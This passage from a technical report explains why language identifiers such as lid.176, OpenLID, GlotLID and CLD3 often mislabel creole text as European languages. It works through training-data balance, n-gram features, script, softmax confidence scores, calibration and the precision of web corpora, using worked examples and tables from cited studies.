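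Evidence that the mix of training text produces the bias is mixed. On OpenLID's test set, the average false positive rate for the seven best-resourced languages was 0.163, about twelve times the 0.014 for the 28 least-resourced ones. The gap was larger in an earlier Facebook identifier with the same architecture, at 0.620 against 0.013. Some of these errors involve no European language. For example, OpenLID almost never returned Yue Chinese (Cantonese) and labelled those sentences as Traditional Chinese. However, the amount of training text had almost no relation to a language's F1, with a correlation of 0.02. Burchell and colleagues explain that some of the smallest languages scored perfectly because their test sentences resembled their training text.

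Van der Goot's largest identifiers learned from 1,000 texts for each language. The best of them did not generally over-predict languages with a large Wikipedia, but it did slightly over-predict English. Its precision on English was 82.75% and its recall 87.80%, so it labelled about 1,061 texts as English when 1,000 were. This excess may not come from the training mix, because the model started from a language model that had already learned from a great deal of English. Some of the texts with other labels were probably also in English, since stray English sentences remained in the data.

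These results support the idea that uneven training data causes part of the bias, but they do not establish it for creoles. No study has trained the same identifier on different mixes of training data and then counted how often it labels creole text as a European language. The evidence from lid.176 is mixed. Caswell and colleagues checked OSCAR, a web corpus sorted by language with lid.176, and found only ten sentences labelled as Haitian Creole, three of them correctly. This fits a low prior for Haitian Creole, although other filters may also have removed text. However, lid.176 often returned Haitian Creole on the text messages that Lent and colleagues collected.

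The kind of training text matters as well as the amount. Van der Goot trained fastText on Wikipedia alone, and its accuracy was 96.6% on Wikipedia text but 71.7% on social media posts. Much creole text online is in posts and messages, whereas lid.176 was trained largely on encyclopedia articles.

### Step 3: the pieces of the text

fastText, the program behind lid.176, OpenLID and GlotLID, is simple enough to follow by hand. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, describe the basic method, and Facebook explains how to adapt it to languages.

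1. The program splits the text into words and each word into character n-grams, and keeps the whole word as well. lid.176 uses n-grams of 2, 3 and 4 characters.
2. It looks up a vector, a short list of numbers, for each of these pieces. A misspelled or unfamiliar word has no vector of its own, but its n-grams do.
3. It averages all the vectors into a single one for the text.
4. For each label, it multiplies every number in the average by a weight and adds up the results. This linear layer gives the label's raw score.
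5. It turns the raw scores into confidence scores.

Training starts with arbitrary vectors and weights and adjusts them to raise the probability of the correct label, averaged over all training sentences. A language with a thousand times as many sentences as another has a thousand times as much influence on this average. fastText has no separate term for the prior probability of each language, so the mix of languages in the training data affects its answers through the vectors and weights.

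Averaging discards word order. Because lid.176 takes its n-grams from inside words, shuffling a sentence's words does not change its scores. For a creole and its lexifier, the program therefore keeps the vocabulary they share but loses much of the grammar that separates them. As Dent and colleagues note in *KréyoLID*, CLD3 works in much the same way, with character n-grams and a small network, and has many of the same weaknesses.

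The Nigerian Pidgin sentence that lid.176 scored as 87.46% English shows the effect. Of its 17 words, 11 are spelled as in English, including "particular", "subject" and "ground". The other six are "pikin" (child), "wey" (who), "wit" (with), "wetin" (what), "dey" (a verb marker) and "sabi" (know). Splitting the sentence into n-grams of two to four characters gives 125 pieces, and 92 of them (74%) come from the 11 English-looking words, which are longer on average. "Particular" alone gives 24, compared with 33 from the six Pidgin words combined.

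Even those 33 pieces look fairly English. Apart from its capital letter, "pikin" occurs whole inside "spiking", and "sabi" occurs inside "disability". Of the nine pieces of "wetin", only "weti" does not occur in "wet" or "meeting". A reader who knows Nigerian Pidgin can recognise the language from any one of these words, and Caswell and colleagues call "wetin" a highly effective marker because it does not occur in English. But its nine pieces make up about 7% of the average. The grammatical words contribute even less. "Wey", which introduces a relative clause, and "dey", which marks a habitual action, together supply six of the 125 pieces.

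These counts of pieces don't measure influence, since training can give some pieces much larger vectors than others. Deleting one word at a time and rerunning lid.176 would show how much each word contributes. Because lid.176 has no Nigerian Pidgin label, even a decisive clue could only have moved the score from English to another wrong label.

Fedorova and colleagues found direct evidence that shared vocabulary can outweigh a clear marker of one language. Spelling usually distinguishes Serbian from Bosnian in words such as "to see", which is "videti" in Serbian and "vidjeti" in Bosnian. Identifiers still confused the two languages in texts with such spellings when other words were common to both. This overlap accounted for about a fifth of a sample of errors on parliamentary speeches in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian.

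Spelling can also help a classifier recognise a creole. Haitian Creole spelling follows pronunciation, which gives the language distinctive n-grams, and lid.176 has a Haitian Creole label that it could learn to associate with them. Nigerian Pidgin writers keep the English spelling of many words. This difference probably helps explain why English scored so much higher on the Pidgin sentence than French did on the Haitian Creole text message, although the lack of a Pidgin label in lid.176 would have had much the same effect.

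An unusual spelling can even lead to a label outside Europe. The Louisiana Creole sentence that Google Translate detected as Bambara contains the letter "ò", which appears in some spellings of West African languages but not in French. The letter may have contributed to the error, but Google's identifier is not public and one example is not enough to establish the cause.

N-grams can also match by chance between unrelated languages. Half of the text that Google's identifier labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times. The n-gram "essa" is the fifth most common run of four letters in Oromo and is common in few other languages. Advertisements for essay-writing services repeat the word so often that it outweighed everything else in the sentence. Caswell and colleagues had trained the identifier on equal amounts of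 text for each language, so it had no built-in preference for English that could have offset the overlap.

In the Oromo case, an English text received an African label. Chance overlap can just as well give a creole text a Polish or Tagalog label, so it does not inherently favor European languages. But a label set with many European languages should produce more accidental matches with them, because each label is another opportunity for a match. No study has counted these matches.

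Short texts are the most vulnerable to these effects because a few misleading pieces can dominate the average. Van der Goot trained and tested identifiers on texts of up to 10, 100 and 1,000 characters. In most set-ups, accuracy was about the same at 100 characters as at 1,000, but at 10 characters even the most robust of the five models broke down. The Singlish sample "treat him makah lah" has 19 characters, including spaces. Errors involving English occurred mainly on short sentences, quotations and sentences with names. Names are particularly difficult because a line made up mostly of them contains hardly any evidence of its language.

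When a text contains little evidence, lid.176 may favor the languages most common in its training data because of how it calculates confidence scores. To save time, it arranges the labels in a tree and reaches each one through a series of two-way choices. Joulin and colleagues use a Huffman tree, which puts common labels near the root and rare ones further down. A label's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. If a text offers no useful clue and every choice is fifty-fifty, a label two choices from the root receives 1/4, and a label ten choices from the root receives 1/1,024. A label's depth roughly reflects its share of the training sentences, so a text without clues receives scores close to those shares, with the most common language first. This follows from the design, but no study has measured how often it decides the label of a creole text.

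### Step 4: the alphabet

Script is an identifier's strongest clue. CLD2 checks it first, and an n-gram identifier learns it in training because, for example, Chinese characters never occur in ordinary Finnish text. Of the errors that van der Goot's best model made on 2,034 languages, 96.7% were between languages that share a script, while 67.1% were between languages of the same family. So an identifier is far more likely to confuse two unrelated languages in the same script than two related languages in different scripts.

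This makes it harder for lid.176 to recognise words that creoles take from languages with other scripts. Singlish speakers write words from Chinese languages, Tamil and Malay in Latin letters, but lid.176 learned Chinese from text in Chinese characters and Tamil from text in the Tamil script. The n-grams in a phrase such as "hum sup", which comes from Cantonese, therefore provide no evidence for Chinese and must count toward some Latin-alphabet language instead. Malay, the only one of these sources normally written in the Latin alphabet, scored far higher than Tamil or Chinese in the Singlish sample. This is the pattern we would expect from the model's design, but the sample is only one sentence, and "makah" does resemble a Malay word.

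In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) tested the effect of script by converting Bulgarian, Macedonian, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian text from Cyrillic to Latin letters and running four identifiers on both versions. All four were almost perfect on the original text. On the converted text, fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID had an F1 of 0 for every language. CLD3 scored 0.76 on Russian and 0.68 on Bulgarian but failed on Macedonian and Serbian, probably because it has separate labels for Russian and Bulgarian in Latin letters. It also has a label for Chinese in Latin letters, so it can identify romanised Mandarin as Chinese.

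Tichý and Libovický also converted Kazakh from Cyrillic to Arabic letters, and all four identifiers scored 0. Caswell and colleagues saw a similar failure on the web, where Kazakh in the Arabic alphabet was labeled Uyghur.

Smaller spelling changes did less damage. When Tichý and Libovický removed the accents from Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese text, as people often do when typing quickly, most of the identifiers kept an F1 above 0.80. Creole writers also leave out accents, but the test included no creoles, and creole text may have fewer other clues to its language than Vietnamese does. Putting a space between every letter of English text was far more harmful because it leaves no n-grams within words. fastText's F1 fell to 0.12, and the other three identifiers scored 0.

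The test on converted Cyrillic text shows that script can decide the result, but not that it favours Europe, because all five languages tested are European and the results omit the labels that the identifiers gave instead. The link to Europe is inferred from which languages use the Latin alphabet. Grave and colleagues list the sizes of twelve Wikipedia editions. Eight are in Latin script, and all eight are in European languages: German, French, Spanish, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Czech and Finnish. The other four are Japanese, Russian, Chinese and Hindi. The list is selective and omits Indonesian, Vietnamese and Turkish, which also use the Latin alphabet and have large Wikipedias. But most well-resourced languages outside Europe, such as Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi, use other scripts. For a text in Latin letters, the labels with the most training data are therefore mostly European,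 even if the identifier isn't biased toward Europe itself.

### Sentences that fit two languages equally well

If training data biases identification toward large languages, the bias should be easiest to see in text that fits two languages equally well. Tichý and Libovický collected such sentences for several pairs of closely related languages. For each pair, they listed the 10,000 most frequent words in each language and searched for sentences containing only words on both lists. They ranked these sentences by how plausible they were in both languages and gave the top 1,200 to native speakers or advanced students, who marked whether each was valid. For example, "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak.

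An identifier that returns a single label must choose between the two languages, and either choice is acceptable. For three language pairs, the table shows the share of sentences that each identifier assigned to the larger and the smaller language. Where the shares do not add up to 100%, the identifier labeled the remaining sentences as a third language.

| Identifier | Czech / Slovak | Spanish / Catalan | Portuguese / Galician |
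|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 38% / 62% | 76% / 15% | 85% / 15% |
| OpenLID | 91% / 9% | 72% / 1% | 68% / 31% |
| GlotLID | 83% / 17% | 81% / 12% | 97% / 2% |
| CLD3 | 71% / 21% | 55% / 34% | 50% / 47% |

The larger language received more labels in 11 of the 12 cases, often by a wide margin. Since the sentences are valid in both languages, this is good evidence that the larger language has a head start. In a fourth pair, Danish and Norwegian, which have about the same number of speakers, the results were closer, and the identifiers did not all prefer the same language.

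The exception is fastText's lid.176, which preferred Slovak to Czech although Slovak has about half as many speakers and less text. That counts against a simple rule that models favor the larger language. The training mix would also suggest the opposite result, because lid.176 does not upsample small languages and so should lean toward Czech more than OpenLID, whose developers reduced the gap between large and small languages. Yet OpenLID labeled 91% of the sentences Czech. Tichý and Libovický call the result surprising and do not explain it. The Slovak sentences in lid.176's training data may be closer in style than the Czech ones to the test sentences, which average only six words, but testing this would require the training data.

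A head start does not fully explain OpenLID's guesses either, since it assigned 27% of the sentences that are valid in both Spanish and Catalan to other languages. It may have labelled some of them as Asturian, a small language related to Spanish and spoken in northern Spain. In the HPLT 3.0 corpus, which OpenLID sorted, Oepen and colleagues estimated that 19% to 31% of the documents labelled as Asturian were in another language, often Spanish. Text in a large language was thus assigned to a small one, which can happen when developers balance their training data.

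All the pairs in this test are European, so it can show a preference for the larger language but not for European languages. A similar test with creoles would be more direct, and suitable sentences are plentiful. Caswell and colleagues give two lines identical in Nigerian Pidgin and English, "Born August 28, 1991" and "Structured, goal-oriented education", and note that the two languages are easier to tell apart in informal writing. Running a few hundred such lines through an identifier that has labels for both languages would show how strongly it prefers English when the text fits both equally.

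## What the top-k confidence scores do and do not show

A confidence score such as "English, 87.46%" measures how well one label fits a text compared with the other labels in the set, not how English the text is. The scores add up to 100% even if every label fits badly. This affects what can be inferred about a creole text from a top-k list, and whether a list full of European languages is evidence of bias.

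### The softmax

The softmax turns the raw score s of label ℓ into a confidence score with this formula:

P(ℓ) = exp(s_ℓ) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_L)]

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and L is the number of labels. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one.

Suppose an identifier has only four labels and gives a Nigerian Pidgin sentence the invented raw scores below. The last column shows the result if its developers add a Nigerian Pidgin label that receives a raw score of 7.

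| Label | Raw score | exp(raw score) | Confidence, four labels | Confidence, five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 148.4 | 91.0% | 11.8% |
| Dutch | 2 | 7.4 | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Tagalog | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Yoruba | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 7 | 1,096.6 | no label | 87.1% |

Subtracting 4 from each of the four original scores gives 1, −2, −2.5 and −3. Every exponential becomes about 55 times smaller, and so does their sum, so English still gets 91.0%. The percentages depend only on the gaps between raw scores. English's raw score is 3 higher than Dutch's, which makes English exp(3), or about 20, times as probable, whether both labels fit the text well or badly. A label can therefore get 91% even when every label fits the text poorly.

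Adding the Pidgin label reduces the confidence score for English from 91.0% to 11.8%, although the sentence and the raw score for English are unchanged. English is still 20 times as probable as Dutch. The 91% showed only that English fitted the sentence better than Dutch, Tagalog and Yoruba did.

The top score also depends on the size of the label set. If the four-label identifier had 172 more labels, each with a raw score of 0, English would get 44.3%. Overlapping labels also split the score between them. *GlotCC* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) reports that this often happened in the first two versions of GlotLID, which had labels both for individual languages and for the larger groupings that contain them, such as Twi and Akan. So a low top score can mean that two labels describe the same language.

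### Hierarchical softmax

GlotLID and OpenLID use the plain softmax, while lid.176 uses a variant called hierarchical softmax, which is a tree of two-way decisions. The tree has 175 decisions for its 176 labels, according to TigreGotico's *fastText lid.176*, the documentation for a converted copy of the model. The formula 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns each decision's raw score x into a probability.

The program builds the tree by joining the two rarest labels first, then keeps joining the two rarest remaining labels or groups. Suppose the training data were 70% English, 20% Dutch, 7% Tagalog and 3% Yoruba. The first decision would be between English and everything else, the second between Dutch and the other two, and the third between Tagalog and Yoruba. If the identifier gave English 91% at the first decision, Dutch 50% at the second and Tagalog 60% at the third, multiplying the probabilities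 along each path would give:

- English: 91%
- Dutch: 9% × 50% = 4.5%
- Tagalog: 9% × 50% × 60% = 2.7%
- Yoruba: 9% × 50% × 40% = 1.8%

This list is almost the same as the one the plain softmax gave, so a reader cannot tell which method produced it. The scores again sum to 100% because each decision splits all the probability that reaches it between two branches, and neither branch is for text that belongs to no label.

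In lid.176, each raw score belongs to a decision in the tree, not to a label. When TigreGotico applied plain softmax to lid.176, the results never matched fastText's. The relationships between labels' confidence scores also depend on the tree, which groups labels by frequency, not by linguistic kinship. Adding a Nigerian Pidgin label could rearrange the tree and change the ratio between the English and Dutch confidence scores. Plain softmax keeps that ratio fixed as long as the two raw scores stay the same.

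A label's depth in the tree affects its score even when the text contains clear clues. If the model gives the correct branch 95% probability at every decision, a label two decisions from the root scores about 90% and a label ten decisions from the root scores about 60%. Training can compensate by making the deeper decisions more certain, so the effect of depth does not prove that lid.176 underrates rare languages.

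No one has tested whether hierarchical softmax contributes to a bias toward European languages. Facebook's later 218-language identifier uses a plain softmax, according to TigreGotico's *fastText lid218e*, but its labels also differ, so comparing it with lid.176 would not isolate the effect of the softmax. A fair test would be to train two identifiers on the same data, one with each type of softmax, and run both on creole text.

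### Scores and mixed-language text

Top-k scores do not show how much of a sentence is in each language, so a sentence that scores 88% English and 4% Malay is not necessarily mostly English with a little Malay. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026) point out in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* that in a fastText identifier with a plain softmax, a sentence's raw scores are the average of its words' raw scores. The softmax then exponentiates these averages, so the final percentages are not proportional to the number of words in each language. For example, suppose an identifier has only two labels, English and Yoruba, and each word has a raw score of 8 for its own language and 0 for the other. A sentence with six English words and four Yoruba words has raw scores of 4.8 and 3.2, which the softmax turns into about 83% English and 17% Yoruba.

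| English words | Yoruba words | English score | Yoruba score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The exponential exaggerates any lead, so a sentence that is 30% Yoruba gets a Yoruba score of 3.9%. Lent and colleagues counted a language as present if it scored 0.1% or more. In this idealised case, that rule would detect even a single Yoruba word.

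A threshold as low as 0.1% can count languages that are not in the text. The documentation of Text, a software library that runs lid.176, lists the top five labels for "Bonjour le monde" (French for "Hello world"). French gets 98.4%, English 0.35%, Italian 0.24%, Occitan 0.09% and Catalan 0.06%. By the 0.1% rule, this greeting contains English and Italian as well as French. A score of a few tenths of a percent can come from a word in another language or from a slight resemblance, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

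In *DIVERS-Bench*, Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) tested whether identifiers can find both languages in a mixed sentence. They collected sentences in ten language pairs, such as English–Hindi and Basque–Spanish, and took each identifier's top two labels as its answer. The best result was from OpenLID, which found both languages in 16.0% of the Basque–Spanish sentences. GlotLID found both in 11.9% of the Basque–Spanish sentences and 10.1% of the English–Indonesian ones. No identifier reached 0.5% on English–Hindi, and most of the other results were also close to zero. The identifiers found exactly one of the two languages in about half of the sentences. Ojo and colleagues report a strong bias toward dominant languages such as English.

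They attribute the failure to the softmax, in which one label's score can rise only if others fall. This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because Franc, which compares 3-gram frequencies and can give several labels scores close to 1, found both languages in at most 1.2% of the sentences for any pair.

Radoła and colleagues tested GlotLID on 500 mixed-language and 500 single-language sentences, comparing two ways of interpreting its top-k list. The results were better but still poor.

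| Rule for reading GlotLID's list | Mixed sentences fully correct | Single-language sentences fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the top two labels | 22% | 0% |
| Accept every label above 10% | 9% | 94% |

Accepting two labels for a sentence in one language is always wrong, and a confidence threshold that avoids this mistake misses most of the mixed-language sentences.

Neither study's language pairs include a creole, and a creole sentence differs from a mixed-language one. Lent and colleagues distinguish creoles from code-switching, in which people proficient in two languages alternate between them. A Nigerian Pidgin speaker who uses the Portuguese-derived word "pikin" is not switching into Portuguese. Even an identifier that traced every word to its source would not identify the language of the sentence.

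### What second to fifth place mean

GlotLID's documentation gives the top three labels for "Hello, world!" as English (99.85%), Sundanese (0.08%) and Indonesian (0.03%). Sundanese, a language of Java, is listed second because the user asked for three labels and some language had to come second. Its score is no evidence that the text has any connection to Java.

Fedorova and colleagues found that relying on the lower-ranked labels can do harm. They combined OpenLID-v3 with GlotLID by requiring the two identifiers to agree. Requiring agreement on the first label gave the lowest false positive rate on all three of their test sets, but it also lost much of the text in low-resource languages. Basing agreement on the top three labels made the results worse. They had expected this, because one label normally gets most of the score and the rest get very little, so agreement among the lower-ranked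 labels is weak evidence about the text.

In *Multi-label Scandinavian Language Identification (SLIDE)*, Fedorova, Frydenberg and colleagues (2025) found that fastText identifiers did best when they returned a single label, even though a sentence can be valid in two closely related languages. They tested Danish, Swedish and the two written forms of Norwegian, and about 5% of their test sentences were valid in more than one of the four. No score threshold for the lower-ranked labels consistently improved the fastText results.

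The second-ranked label can still be informative when its score is close to the first. TigreGotico compared a compressed copy of lid.176 with the original on 59 short samples, each in a different language. Rounding the model's numbers changed two of the labels, one of them from Haitian Creole to Piedmontese, a Romance language of north-western Italy. Haitian Creole and Piedmontese must have had nearly equal scores on that sample before the rounding, probably because they share Romance vocabulary, but this is a single case.

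Counting how often each label appears in the top-k lists across a corpus gives a close second and a distant one the same weight. Suppose that lid.176 scored each of 1,000 Nigerian Pidgin sentences as 88% English, gave the same four other European languages 0.2% each, and divided the remaining 11.2% evenly among the other 171 labels. Counting the top-five labels would give each of the five languages 1,000, so the four low-scoring languages would make up 80% of the total. Adding up the scores instead would give English 880 and each of the other four 2.

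This problem could affect the apparent bias toward European languages in the 2021 study. Lent and colleagues do not say whether they counted only first choices or every place in the list. If some places went to labels with scores near zero, small accidents of spelling could have decided them, and the large number of European labels would matter more than any resemblance to European languages. The scores in each place would show how far this explains the result.

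### Does 90% confidence mean right 90% of the time?

An identifier is well calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that it is right on about 90% of the texts where it reports 90% confidence. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), which studies text classifiers in general, describes the usual test. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose an identifier labels 800 texts with an average confidence of 95% and gets 760 (95%) right, then labels another 200 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 80 (40%) right. The gaps are 0 and 20 points, and the weighted average is 4 points.

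The same study notes that random guessing can be perfectly calibrated, because a classifier that always reports 50% confidence between two equally common answers is right half the time. Calibration therefore measures whether an identifier's confidence scores match how often it is right, not how good it is at identifying languages. The study separately requires that a classifier report high uncertainty on inputs unlike its training data.

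Kargaran and colleagues judged GlotLID's calibration acceptable on languages that have labels. They rejected Franc as a baseline partly because it gives its first choice a score of 1.0 and several others almost as much. The documentation for lid.176 describes the model as well calibrated on a sentence or more and prone to inflated scores on very short texts, but gives no measurements.

An end-of-line marker may explain the trouble with short texts. According to TigreGotico, lid.176 adds this marker to every text, and the marker's vector acts as a strong learned prior. Because the program averages the vectors, the marker has more influence in a two-word message than in a paragraph. Radoła and colleagues measured a related weakness in GlotLID, which gave the correct label an average score of 0.98 on whole sentences but 0.31 on single words. It also labelled the informal English line "i the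 same lady how u doing" as Norwegian.

Calibration on languages with labels does not carry over to out-of-model languages. An identifier with no label for Nigerian Pidgin is wrong whichever label it gives, so a calibrated score would be close to zero for every label. lid.176 instead gave English a score of 87.46%. Suppose an identifier scores 1,000 texts at 90%, and 300 of them are in out-of-model languages. If it is right on 90% of the other 700, it is right on 630 texts, or 63% of the total. A 90% score that is accurate on a standard test set would then be far too high on the web.

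Nobody appears to have published a calibration study of identifiers on creoles they were not trained to recognise. The closest evidence is from Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, who report that identifiers sometimes label text in unfamiliar scripts with high confidence. They trace this to the way fastText stores n-grams. It assigns each n-gram to one of a fixed number of slots, two million in lid.176, and all n-grams in a slot share the same vector. An n-gram that never occurred in training therefore gets the vector of one that did. They argue that this inflates the scores of languages with a lot of training text and of languages with very many characters, such as Chinese. This could favour large European languages, but they do not measure the effect on creoles. It is probably smaller on creoles than on new scripts, since most short sequences of Latin letters occur somewhere in the training data.

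Even for languages with labels, the same score can mean different things in different languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on the FineWeb 2 corpus, compared language models trained on web text above different GlotLID scores. The minimum score that produced the best models was above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian but about 0.3 for Swahili, which still removed almost 65% of the Swahili text. The comparison measured the quality of the models, so it does not show how many of the labels were right. GlotLID's documentation gives one reason for such differences. A score of 0.6 is high for a language that is very similar to another, as Bambara is to Dyula in West Africa, because part of the score goes to the other language, while 0.9 may not be high for a language without such a neighbour.

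### How to read a top-k list

Before running the identifier, it helps to list the languages the text could plausibly be in, including the creole, its sister creoles and its lexifier, and to check which of them have labels. If the creole has no label, as with Nigerian Pidgin in lid.176, the scores can at most indicate which labeled languages the text resembles.

Lent and colleagues partly followed this approach when they switched from the top five labels to hand-picked languages. Accidental labels such as Tagalog could then no longer affect how they grouped the sentences. The results were also easier to interpret, because each score was for a language they had a reason to ask about.

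The identifier did not change, however, and neither did its English score for the Pidgin sentence. The label set also limited the choice of candidates. Of the four West African languages that Lent and colleagues name as influences on Nigerian Pidgin or Haitian Creole, only Yoruba has a label in lid.176. A hand-picked list also cannot reveal a language that nobody thought to include. The list for Haitian Creole left out Haitian Creole itself, and the only sign of the omission was that the three listed candidates had low scores.

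Keeping the original scores made that warning visible. GlotLID's documentation offers two ways to restrict an identifier to chosen languages. One computes the softmax over all labels and then discards the unwanted ones, and the other discards them before computing the softmax. In the four-label example, restricting the list to English and Yoruba gives 91.0% and 1.7% by the first method and 98.2% and 1.8% by the second. The first leaves 7.3% unaccounted for, while the second spreads it over the remaining labels and makes English look more certain. The second method also requires a raw score for each label, which lid.176 does not have. Dent and colleagues warn that restricting a softmax in this way can make an identifier unstable.

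Raw scores, where they are available, can show a poor fit that the percentages do not. If ordinary English sentences usually get a raw score of 12 for English and a Pidgin sentence gets 5, the Pidgin sentence is a poor match even if the softmax turns that 5 into 91%. *Language Model Adaptation for Language and Dialect Identification of Text* (2019) tested the gap between the best and second-best raw scores as a measure of confidence, but the gap does not show this kind of poor fit either, because subtracting 4 from every score changes neither the gap nor the softmax.

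Raw scores are only a hint, because softmax training depends on the differences between them, not their absolute level. They may not be comparable across labels either. *What Language is This?* (2026) presents UniLID, an identifier that learns separately for each language how often each word piece occurs. Each label's score included an offset for unseen word pieces, and this offset differed by language and needed correcting. Misclassified text mostly received labels with fewer than 18,000 training samples, or the labels of four larger languages whose word-piece statistics were unusually spread out. The errors were therefore mostly toward labels with little data, the opposite of a bias toward well-resourced European languages.

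The most reliable check on confidence scores is a sample that speakers of the languages have labelled. The sample should come from the same source as the text under study, because scores on encyclopedia articles are weak evidence about scores on text messages. If speakers confirm 90 of 100 labels that the identifier scored at around 90%, the true share of correct labels at that score is probably between 83% and 94%. This measures precision. To measure how many creole texts the identifier labels as English, researchers need a second sample, of texts that speakers have confirmed are in the creole.

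## Effects on text collected from the web

The label an identifier gives a web page determines which corpus the page joins. Wrong labels damage creole corpora much more than English or French ones, because the web has far more English and French than any creole.

### How developers build a web corpus

Projects differ in the details, but most follow the same steps.

1. A crawler follows links and saves pages. Common Crawl does this for most projects and releases the results in snapshots.
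2. Software extracts the text, and developers split it into lines or sentences or keep each document whole.
3. An identifier labels each piece.
4. Developers discard pieces whose top confidence score is below a cut-off.
5. Further filters remove duplicates, menus, computer code and endlessly repeated phrases.

*Identifying Rare Languages in Common Crawl Data is a Needles-in-a-Haystack Problem* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez et al., 2025), the published version of *KréyoLID*, uses a single snapshot from December 2024 with 2.6 billion pages and 21 terabytes of text. *FineWeb2* describes a 20-terabyte corpus filtered from 96 snapshots.

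Whether an identifier labels lines or whole documents matters for creoles, because people often publish them alongside the lexifier, for example in bilingual books. Grave and colleagues labelled Common Crawl line by line, and the OSCAR project adopted their method. FineWeb 2 and HPLT 3.0 label whole documents. If a page from Martinique has 60 lines of French and 40 of Lesser Antillean Creole, labelling each line can add text to both corpora, though short lines are easy to misidentify. Labelling the whole page will probably put all of it in the French corpus.

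Caswell and colleagues combined the two methods by labelling every sentence, giving the document its most common label, and keeping only the sentences with that label. On the page from Martinique, this rule would delete the 40 creole lines even if the identifier had labelled all of them correctly. They accepted some loss on multilingual pages because the rule removed a great deal of noise.

### European text in small-language corpora

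The precision of a web corpus depends on how rare its language is. Caswell and colleagues give the formula

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

Here x is the share of the web that is in the language, r is the identifier's recall, and f is its false positive rate. The identifier correctly labels a share xr of the web as being in the language and wrongly labels a share (1 − x)f as being in it.

Their example is an identifier with 99% precision, 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% on a balanced test set. Suppose the web has 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the target language. The identifier finds 9,900 of them, but it also wrongly labels 0.01% of the other pages, about 10 million, as being in that language. Less than 0.1% of the resulting corpus is in the right language.

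The table applies the formula to other cases, with recall fixed at 99%.

| Share of the web in the language | Precision if f = 1% | Precision if f = 0.01% | Precision if f = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 page in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 page in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 page in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 99% |

For half the corpus to be correct, the false-positive rate f must be about as small as x, the language's share of web pages. In the example of Caswell and colleagues, this means one wrong label per 10 million pages, and test sets are far too small to confirm such a rate. Dent and colleagues ran GlotLID on 9,800 French Wikipedia articles, and it labelled none of them as French Guianese Creole. That result shows only that the rate is probably below 0.03%, a limit about 3,000 times higher than the required rate.

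Average false positive rates can also mislead. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured an average of 0.006% for GlotLID across 1,351 languages, but many of those languages are easy to distinguish from Nigerian Pidgin. For a Pidgin corpus, the most important figure is the share of English pages labeled as Pidgin, since English is both similar to Pidgin and extremely common. Caswell and colleagues recommend reporting the rate for major web languages separately.

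"Language ID in the Wild" (Caswell et al., 2020) describes identifiers trained on up to 1,629 languages, with a median F1 of 97.9% on test data. A trial crawl with a 648-language version produced very noisy text, so the researchers ran a 224-language version, with a median F1 of 96.8% on test data, on about 100 billion documents to study the errors. Fluent speakers, or speakers of a closely related language, then checked at least 100 sentences for each of 17 languages. In a typical language, only about 5% of the sentences had been correctly identified, and in nine of the 17 the figure was below 10%.

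| Label | Sentences in the right language | Known source of wrong text |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 0% | Probably Portuguese and Papiamento |
| Zhuang (southern China) | 1% | German containing invisible hyphens |
| Swiss German | 2% | Probably Standard German |
| Oromo | 5% | English advertisements for essays |
| Cherokee | 16% | English decorated with Cherokee letters |
| Chechen | 24% | Russian with a space between all letters |
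| Divehi (Maldives) | 98.8% | Very little, because no other language uses its script |

Most of the wrong text in the table is European text mislabeled as another language, the reverse of a bias toward European languages. The identifier's balanced training data made these errors more likely. Cherokee's distinctive script did not fully prevent them, because some of its letters look like Latin ones and people use them to decorate English.

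The identifier also labelled ordinary English text as Nigerian Pidgin, including a product description about "a stronger strap for a secure fit". Caswell and colleagues describe building a clean Pidgin corpus from the web as exceedingly difficult because English is so common and so similar to Pidgin.

Caswell and colleagues checked the 30 smallest corpora in OSCAR and found that the median corpus was about 89% correct but had fewer than 40 sentences. They expect this pattern from lid.176, the language identifier used to build OSCAR, whose developers did not upsample small languages.

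### An audit of five public datasets

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked 205 corpora from five datasets already used in research. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix pair sentences with their translations, while OSCAR and mC4 contain text in one language at a time. Fifty-one volunteers read up to about 100 lines from most corpora and marked each line as correct, mistranslated, in the wrong language or not language at all. They found no correct lines in 15 corpora, and fewer than half of the lines they read were usable in 87 corpora.

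| Dataset | Identifier | Correct, each language counted equally | Correct, weighted by corpus size | Wrong language | Not language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | fastText | 29% | 54% | 9% | 31% |
| ParaCrawl | CLD2 | 76% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| WikiMatrix | fastText | 24% | 51% | 6% | 2% |
| OSCAR | fastText | 87% | 99% | 6% | 7% |
| mC4 | CLD3 | 72% | 93% | 16% | 11% |

The last two columns count each language equally. In the three translation datasets, the remaining lines were mistranslations, which made up 68% of WikiMatrix.

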